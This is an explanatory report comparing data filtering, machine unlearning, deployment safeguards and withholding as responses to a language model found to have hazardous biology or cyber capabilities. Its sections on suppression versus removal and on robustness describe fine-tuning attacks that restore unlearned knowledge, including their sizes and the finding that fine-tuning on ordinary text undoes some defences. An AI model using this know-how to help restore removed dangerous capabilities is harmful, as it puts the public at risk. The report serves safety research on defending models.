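# Retraining, unlearning, guarding or withholding an AI model found to be dangerous after training

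## What a developer can do when a finished model proves too dangerous

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it collected from the public web. That text includes virology papers, chemistry textbooks and descriptions of software vulnerabilities, and a model that learns from it may be able to seriously help someone planning a biological attack or a break-in to a computer network. Developers usually test for this late in development. If the tests show that the model is too dangerous, the developer can train again on data without the hazardous material, try to remove the capability from the existing model, release the model with safeguards, or withhold it.

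### From frozen data to a test result

Training begins with choosing the data, a decision that is expensive to change later. The developer gathers documents, removes duplicates and anything it does not want the model to learn from, and finalizes the collection. Removing text on a hazardous subject at this stage is called data filtering. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in the collection by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Mid-training, also called annealing, is a shorter run on selected high-quality text. In post-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning turn the pretrained network into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that uses tools. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

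Developers use most of a model's training text in pretraining, the first stage of training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For a model of fixed size, compute grows roughly in step with the number of tokens, so pretraining used about ten elevenths of the total. The researchers left out the instruction fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through, so the proportions differ in a real product, but post-training only adds to the compute a developer has used by the time anyone can test the finished assistant.

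Developers can test checkpoints before training ends, but a reassuring result from the middle of pretraining is weak evidence about the final system. A checkpoint at that stage mostly continues text. It does not reliably follow instructions, plan or operate software, and serious help with a cyberattack depends on those abilities. Developers can also discover abruptly that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations of an upcoming model, Astra, "over the past few days", and says the company reached its conclusion about them the night before the announcement.

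### Hazard thresholds and the words "cannot rule out"

A hazard threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI uses two thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a model needs safeguards before deployment if it reaches High and during development if it reaches Critical. Safeguards during development make sense if a model can do damage inside the laboratory, a risk OpenAI raised again in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*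 (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels and applies some mitigations before a model reaches them.

No test directly shows whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so developers have to make a judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, then management decides. New data can reopen the question. Google DeepMind combines early-warning tests with a broader analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not describe the capability tests in detail.

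Better tests would help, but part of the difficulty is what the thresholds describe. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier OpenAI definition that placed a model at high risk if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training who wanted to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. This definition describes what a person and a model can do together in the physical world. Measuring that directly would require novices to try to build weapons, some with the model and some without, and no responsible laboratory will run that trial to the end.

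Developers therefore use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks and expert review, which are much better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that fails questions about the individual steps of a process probably cannot guide anyone through the whole of it. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument for safety, but the danger remains unproven because the user may still fail in the lab. This is why so many announcements use a double negative. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" significant help with such weapons from Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra's cyber capability. A developer choosing a remedy may have to decide whether to scrap an expensive training run over a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

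### The four remedies and how to compare them

Retraining means discarding the weights, filtering the data and running the training again. The new model never sees the removed text.

Unlearning makes a trained model lose chosen knowledge or a capability, usually through a short period of further training. The developer supplies a forget set, with example text covering what the model should lose, and a retain set covering what it should keep. Researchers have also tried following unlearning with partial retraining, which takes more compute than unlearning alone but less than full retraining.

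Guarding leaves the capability in the model and adds deployment safeguards: refusal training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

Withholding means that the developer does not release the model, at least until something changes.

This report compares these options by the compute and money they require, the useful abilities the model loses, the delay between the bad test result and a release, and robustness. Robustness is the effort an adversary needs to make the dangerous capability available again. It includes tamper resistance, the amount of further training or other alteration a model withstands before the capability returns. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

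### What unlearning meant before it concerned weapons

Efforts to get the result of retraining without retraining from scratch began in privacy and computer security. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang proposed that systems should be able to forget a piece of training data along with everything derived from it. This would help when a user withdraws personal data, or when an attacker has slipped false examples into a malware detector's training set. They also described a colleague who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the colleague kept receiving news about the show even after he deleted the search.

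Retraining without the offending data solves all of these problems but is slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, needed over a day to retrain on one real-world data set. Cao and Yang's faster method works for learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a few totals. Suppose one such total is G = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), where each x is a training example. To forget example xₖ, the system computes G − g(xₖ) and updates the model from the new total. With this method, Zozzle took less than a second. Cao and Yang judged a forgetting system by its completeness and timeliness, which are similar to robustness and delay.

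A neural network has no running total from which one record's contribution can be subtracted. Each adjustment of the weights starts from the weights that all earlier adjustments produced, so one document influences every later adjustment. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) sets a strict standard for unlearning, under which training on a data set D plus a record d and then unlearning d must yield the same distribution of models as training on D alone. The standard refers to a distribution because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data give different weights.

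Their method meets the standard by reducing how much must be retrained. They split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. They add each shard's data to training one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint before each new slice. When a deletion request arrives, they retrain only the model whose shard held the record, starting from the last checkpoint saved before training reached that record. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a data set of purchases and 2.45 times faster on SVHN, a set of house-number images. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy dropped by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained model cut that loss to about two points.

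None of this helps a developer who already has a dangerous model because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, the splitting has to happen before training and can't be added afterward.

Removing a capability is also different from deleting records, where there is, at least in principle, a list of items to find. No such list exists for "help with making a toxic molecule". Bogen and colleagues observe that formulas for toxic molecules follow from the contents of a high-school chemistry course. A developer who deletes only the alarming documents therefore leaves in the knowledge needed to derive those formulas, but deleting that knowledge too would leave the model unable to do chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

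Success also means something different when the target is a dangerous capability rather than private data. In the privacy setting, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the forget set and retain set divide up the training data, and the aim is a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone. For a capability, both sets are curated examples that need not come from the training data. The developer wants a model that does badly on the hazardous subject, even when someone works hard to draw the knowledge out, and well on everything else. This is easier than privacy in that a harmless trace of a virology paper can stay in the weights, but harder in that deleting every flagged document may not be enough.

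Researchers often call retraining the gold standard of unlearning, though Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks. Retraining a model without particular documents guarantees that they had no influence on its weights. Whether the capability is gone depends on what the developer filtered out, and a user can still paste the missing information into a prompt.

### Suppression, removal and the fine-tuning attack

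Suppression makes a model unlikely to display a capability but leaves the capability in the weights. Removal means that an adversary with the weights would need at least as much effort to recover the capability as to teach it from scratch. Someone who only chats with the model may not notice a difference between the two.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with Korean standing in for the hazardous knowledge. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, and called it the oracle because it showed what perfect filtering would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they gave both models more Korean text, the bilingual model regained its Korean much faster than the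 oracle learned it. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean. These are toy models, and the speeds may not carry over to virology in a large one. Still, the result weakens any claim that knowledge has been removed when the only evidence is the model's outputs.

The last step of that experiment was a fine-tuning attack, in which an adversary, or a tester playing one, trains the model further to restore a removed or suppressed capability. Testers record how much of the capability returns and after how much training. Since anyone with enough text can teach a model a subject, the useful comparison is with a model that never learned it. Such attacks take little computation compared with the training they undo. The largest one that O'Brien and colleagues ran used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number their models had trained on, and took about 17 hours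 on two graphics processors.

A variant that fine-tunes on harmless text gives stronger evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports fine-tuning unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Their scores on hazardous biology returned to about the original level, in most cases within 100 steps. So little training on ordinary web pages could hardly have taught the models that much specialist biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) found that, for knowledge from pretraining, its attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy against every method it evaluated, provided that unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. That condition matters because a method can always remove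 more knowledge by doing more damage to the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to cause damage well beyond the target.

A model that survives one fine-tuning attack may still fail against an attacker who uses more text or spends more time. Any such attacker must be able to change the model's weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, only a thief, an insider or a customer of a fine-tuning service can do that.

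### What WMDP measures

Most of these experiments need a score for hazardous knowledge, usually from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The version that Li and colleagues describe has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Specialists wrote questions on the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge so that the benchmark would not serve as a manual. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The two models that Li and colleagues tested scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the benchmark tracks the hazardous knowledge it is meant to represent.

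The WMDP benchmark measures only knowledge. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. WMDP does not test whether a model can read a photograph of a failed experiment, run software over many steps, or reason about a document that the user supplies, and a developer facing the threshold decision needs to know about all three.

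The benchmark is flawed even as a test of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model that scores in the forties may know nothing relevant. They made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and, instead of showing the model a list of options, measures the probability it gives each answer separately. An attack on the internal activations of their filtered models raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the other, and they suspect that the models had picked up tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

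## The case for retraining on filtered data

Supporters of retraining argue that the reliable remedy for a dangerous model is to train a new one that never learns the hazardous material. Pretraining gives a model almost any ability that its text supports, wanted or not, and post-training mostly draws out and shapes those abilities. Refusal training and unlearning both start from a network that has already learned the hazardous material, and adversaries keep getting that material back out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) has it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue the same about harmful and toxic text.

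An attacker who wants to misuse a model retrained on filtered data must teach it the dangerous subject from scratch, which takes suitable text, computing power and some skill. O'Brien and colleagues point out that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only while users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors, so they offer little protection once anyone can download the weights. Filtering the training data also helps when the model stays on the developer's servers. If the model still lacks the knowledge after heavy tampering, the developer can argue that it is unable to help with a weapon, which is a stronger claim than that it will refuse.

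### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages, so that a check using very little compute could clear most documents and only the rest needed a more compute-intensive one.

The low-compute check is a list of keywords. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, pick out scientific terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP forget set for biology, then review each term again. They kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In a labelled test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It flags plenty of harmless science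 because it includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 documents to identify hazardous biology. Almost all their expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge appears online in other forms, so they had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles and added those to the training examples. The classifier reads each flagged document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the document. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two stages removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents. The much lower cutoff shows that the researchers were willing to discard a lot of harmless text to avoid missing hazardous text.

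A developer can also skip the classifier and remove every document the keyword list flags. O'Brien and colleagues call this the strong filter when they use it throughout training, and it removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. Their weak filter uses the list alone in pretraining and adds the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the training compute.

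They then trained their 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on either the original data or a filtered version of it, repeating a little of the filtered data so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives the scores. Both hazardous-biology columns use the stricter versions of WMDP, on which guessing scores about 25%. MMLU is an exam-style test in 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

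| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
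| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filter reduced accuracy to about chance when answers were scored separately. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored 9 to 12 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Either leftover knowledge or leftover test-taking tricks could explain the remainder. The researchers ruled out the possibility that scores fell because filtering had removed examples of the test format. They trained an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened for biology. Both gained about two points, and the filtered model stayed almost ten points behind.

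The weak filter did no visible harm to the general scores, while the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model's average is almost two points higher than the unfiltered model's, but that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores vary a lot, and the extra multiple-choice training alone raised the unfiltered model's score by nearly ten points. Without LAMBADA, the two averages are 59.0% and 59.2%.

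### Holding up under fine-tuning

Filtering was no better than the best defence added after training, as long as nobody altered the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, and with a variant that adds adversarial training. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, while filtering lowered scores slightly more when each answer was scored separately.

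The researchers report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning throughout a 305-million-token attack and lasted more than ten times as long as the post-training defences. The attack made two passes over the WMDP forget set, for a total of 10,000 steps. They ran it four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting a small set of added ones. In earlier studies that used fine-tuning to restore hazardous biology knowledge in models with at least a billion weights, the longest attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps.

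Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid the protection from circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could undo circuit breaking by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more. The researchers think finding good text to train on would be harder, and they note that making the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000. Their argument is reasonable for knowledge that exists only in specialists' heads, but weaker for published science, since the papers in their own attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature, and an attacker wouldn't need to write test questions. A search tool can also supply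 the missing knowledge, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and so can a user's prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing overall improvement over filtering alone when they also trained models on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with wrong facts, then mixed the result into mid-training. This slowed the attacks slightly on multiple-choice questions, but hazardous-biology scores went up on some measures. They suspect that the added biology text made the models better at guessing.

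### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous and harmless text often appear in the same document. GPT-2, a language model that Radford and others trained on English documents in 2019, learned some basic French from stray quotations. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. Only about 23% of the documents in their web text had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering by document therefore discards that non-medical half and still misses the medical passages in the remaining documents.

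To label billions of individual tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They used one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and had Claude models describe the features and pick out about 600 medical ones. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any medical feature at all, so it covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter".

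Running this over an entire training set would cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words on either side of "virus" determine whether it is a medical or a computer security term.

They then tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. In ordinary pretraining the model minimizes a loss,

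L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which falls as the model gives each actual next token xₜ a higher probability. Loss masking multiplies each term by mₜ, which is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words as context, but nothing in training rewards it for predicting them. Removal goes further and also replaces each flagged token in the input with a placeholder. Masking keeps the sentences intact, at the risk that the model works out something about medicine from the context. Removal closes off that route but leaves holes in the text.

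Rathi and Radford compared the two methods with document filtering by training models of 521 million weights with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering harmed the models' performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of performance in medicine.

Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering slows a model's learning of an unwanted subject, in this case medicine. They fitted a curve to the unfiltered models, showing how loss on medical text falls as training compute rises. If a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches some medical loss, the curve gives the smaller amount C_b that an unfiltered model would need to reach it, and the slowdown is C_f / C_b. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. It grew with model size, which is encouraging for the use of filtering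 on frontier models.

The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than it looks. Rathi and Radford used compute-optimal training, in which the amount of data grows roughly in proportion to model size, so their largest model would have taken about 900 times the compute of their smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 implies a comparison with an unfiltered model smaller than any in that range, so the number seems to come from extending the curve. As the researchers point out, measuring loss on medical text also makes masking look more effective than it is, because masking acts directly on that loss.

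Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models with questions. After either kind of filtering, the models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered ones on one of these sets and on the medical part of MMLU. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' open-ended answers to common health questions, and token filtering harmed these answers far more than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in their text, but a drop of up to twentyfold in a figure caption. In one answer, a token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

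Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. The biology result matters most, because a developer who filters out dangerous virology wants to keep the rest of the life sciences. However, Rathi and Radford's test was easier than making that separation, because they classed virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine and filtered them all out, keeping only the non-medical parts of biochemistry and genetics.

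A model that knows nothing about a subject might also be harder to control when a user brings it up. Other researchers found that less exposure to toxic text made models worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The masking model did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

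Their explanation is that this kind of refusal only requires a model to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easy to learn. As this explanation predicts, they also found that the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

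### How good the labels have to be

All of these filters depend on classifiers that make mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier differed from their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they flipped further labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the cutoff and discarding more text. This removes nearly all of the hazardous text and a good part of the harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though its performance on everything drops somewhat.

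Anthropic's experiment shows how hard it is to pick a good classifier in advance. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of classifier for removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from simple string matching to a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the text. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude generate harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. The prompted Claude did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents caught, and a perfect score is 1.

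Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole training set, so Chen and colleagues had the small model scan everything and, in one version, added the prompted Claude as a second check. They then pretrained models from scratch on the filtered data. The model filtered with the second check did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one, so adding the supposedly best classifier had made the filter useless. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that classifiers with higher scores did make better filters, and they scored theirs partly on real web pages. Test documents should evidently look like the training data, but even then the only way to confirm that a filter works is to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

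Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. At the cutoff they chose, they found no significant loss on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose, though the mathematics results were noisy. The experiment is decent evidence that a large developer can filter its data without hurting the model's other abilities. It is only weak evidence that the filter would make a dangerous model safe, because a model that starts less than nine points above guessing has little hazardous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the reduction a fine-tuning attack would reverse.

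### How far filtering beats unlearning

Rathi and Radford attacked their models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until each model's loss on medical text matched that of the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random noise. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal 13 times. The result for document filtering seems to conflict with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who report a more than tenfold advantage for it.

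| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Hazardous biology | Most of medicine |
| Model size in this comparison | 6.9 billion weights | 1.8 billion weights |
| Document filter | Set to miss almost nothing | Set to balance misses against false alarms |
| Post-training method compared | Circuit breaking | RMU |
| Measure of recovery | Scores on hazard questions during a fixed attack | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss |
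| Advantage of document filtering | More than 10 times | 1.5 times |

The choice of unlearning method probably explains little of the gap. Both teams relied on the same earlier benchmark of tampering attacks, on which circuit breaking and RMU ranked among the strongest methods available.

The measures of recovery differ more. Rathi and Radford count the tokens needed for a complete recovery, so a defence that loses nearly all its effect immediately and the rest slowly can look almost as strong as one that weakens evenly. Their RMU model began with a far higher loss on medical text than any filtered model, but recovered most of the way within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. O'Brien and colleagues tracked the scores during the attack, which exposes an early collapse. Their measure is more useful to a developer worried about misuse, because an attacker doesn't need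 the last few percent of recovery.

The two studies' results may differ mainly because their filters did. O'Brien and colleagues filtered for a narrow subject and discarded any pretraining document with two suspicious words. Rathi and Radford's document filter covered a very broad subject and used a balanced cutoff, and it let through every medical passage in a document that was mostly about something else. Their 30-fold slowdown suggests that the model had already learned a fair amount of medicine before the attack. When they removed those passages too, by filtering tokens, the advantage over unlearning rose to a factor of 13, close to what O'Brien and colleagues report. If this reading is right, the results are consistent, with thorough filtering beating unlearning by roughly a factor of ten and a leaky filter barely beating it. Neither team tested the other's filter or unlearning method,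 so this remains an inference.

### From research models to a frontier model

All of these models were built for research, and none of the three teams retrained a product that had failed a hazard test. O'Brien and colleagues mention that several frontier developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar complaint about model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models.

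That work also lists as unsolved how filtering scales to larger models and data sets, to other languages and to images. The trends in Rathi and Radford's data are mixed. As models grew, filtering made more of the training compute useless for learning medicine, but recovering the lost ability also took less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. By that second measure, RMU weakened even faster, so filtering's advantage over unlearning widened. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

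Filtering would have a more basic weakness if a model could work out a dangerous capability from text that every filter would approve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats whether this is possible, and how much harmless text it would take, as open questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautiously supports filtering, including as protection against tampering, but finds that it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

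Discarding text may also reduce a model's capabilities more as training budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough compute, the best filter for low-quality text can be no filter at all. Hazard filters serve another purpose and usually remove less, so the result does not carry over directly. But it suggests that a large model can learn something useful even from text that looks worthless, and that a developer should not assume that discarding the 8% had no effect on capabilities.

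A developer that retrains a dangerous model on filtered data has to go back close to the beginning of pretraining. Continuing from a checkpoint halfway through would save money, but Rathi and Radford found that in models of up to 521 million weights, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They also see a benefit in this finding. Because most of the effect comes early, a developer could start from the filtered model and train the missing subject back in for trusted users at a reasonable cost, while an adversary would still find it expensive.

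## The case for unlearning in the trained model

A developer who discards a model's weights because of their knowledge of viruses also loses their knowledge of programming, law and French, and has to pay to train all of it again. Unlearning instead changes the existing weights in a short further training run. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes retraining a large model from scratch as "often prohibitively expensive" when the problem is discovered only after release.

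Unlearning needs very little text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Each method used 1,600 passages on hazardous biology as the forget set and at most 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set, with no passage longer than 512 tokens. The two sets total at most about 1.6 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their filtered models on 550 billion.

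An unlearning run is short, so a developer can repeat it if the first attempt removes too much or too little virology. The developer can change the forget set and start again from the same weights, whereas each new attempt at filtering the training data requires another full training run. The developer can also limit the forget set to the exact subject on which the model failed its hazard test.

The developer also keeps the original model. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, who need the dangerous knowledge for defensive work. They also propose that when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model on hazardous text, the developer apply unlearning to the customer's version before serving it. Filtering the original training data can't remove text that a customer adds later.

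### Making the text unpredictable

The simplest methods use the loss from ordinary pretraining, −log p for each actual next token, averaged over a passage. Gradient difference raises this loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimizing

L = −L_forget + α L_retain,

where α sets how much weight the retain set gets. With α = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent on the hazardous text.

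For one update, the developer takes a few hazardous passages and a few ordinary ones, runs the model on both, and computes the two gradients. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights θ would raise that loss fastest. With a small step size η, the new weights are

θ′ = θ + η ∇L_forget − ηα ∇L_retain.

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting the hazardous passages, and the minus sign makes it better at the ordinary ones.

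The trouble with this method is that the loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.8, the loss on that word is 0.22. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. Training therefore keeps damaging the model long after it has become useless on the subject, and the damage spreads to its other abilities. In the tests by Che and colleagues, gradient difference lowered the model's score on hazardous biology from 70% to 25%, which is chance, but it also lowered the model's rating on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 0.78 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

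Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Its forget term is

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the hazardous answer, p is the current one, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As p falls far below p₀, the term approaches zero and so does its gradient. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that NPO still wrecked the model on a subject as broad as biology until they added a retain term.

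Entropy maximization sets a natural limit. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that maximum is about 10.8. The developer minimizes −H on the forget set plus the usual loss on the retain set. Gradient difference only requires that the right word become unlikely, so the model may end up confident in some wrong word. Entropy maximization leads it towards having no preference at all.

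### Redirecting the activations

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works inside the network. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers, its activation vector h, which later layers use to work out what comes next. The developer picks one layer, draws a random direction u of length 1, and keeps it fixed. RMU then minimizes

L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²,

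where c sets how long the random target vector is and h₀ is the activation of the original, unchanged model. On hazardous text, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the text was about. On ordinary text they should receive what they always did.

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose a hazardous token gives h = (3, 1), the random direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 20. The target is then c·u = (12, 16), and its squared distance from h is (3 − 12)² + (1 − 16)² = 306. The gradient with respect to h is 2(h − c·u) = (−18, −30). A step of 0.1 against it moves h to (4.8, 4.0) and reduces the squared distance to about 196. The developer can't set activations directly, so the real update uses this gradient to change the weights that produced h.

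The retain term has no effect on that first update, because the model is still identical to the original and h − h₀ is zero. Once an update has moved the activations on ordinary text, the term pulls them back toward their original values. The method uses little memory, because Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer and changed only that layer and the two before it. This let them apply it to a model with 34 billion weights.

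Łucki and colleagues describe the resulting model as working like a switch that is very sensitive to keywords. A hazardous concept in the prompt distorts the activations of all later tokens, and the model produces gibberish.

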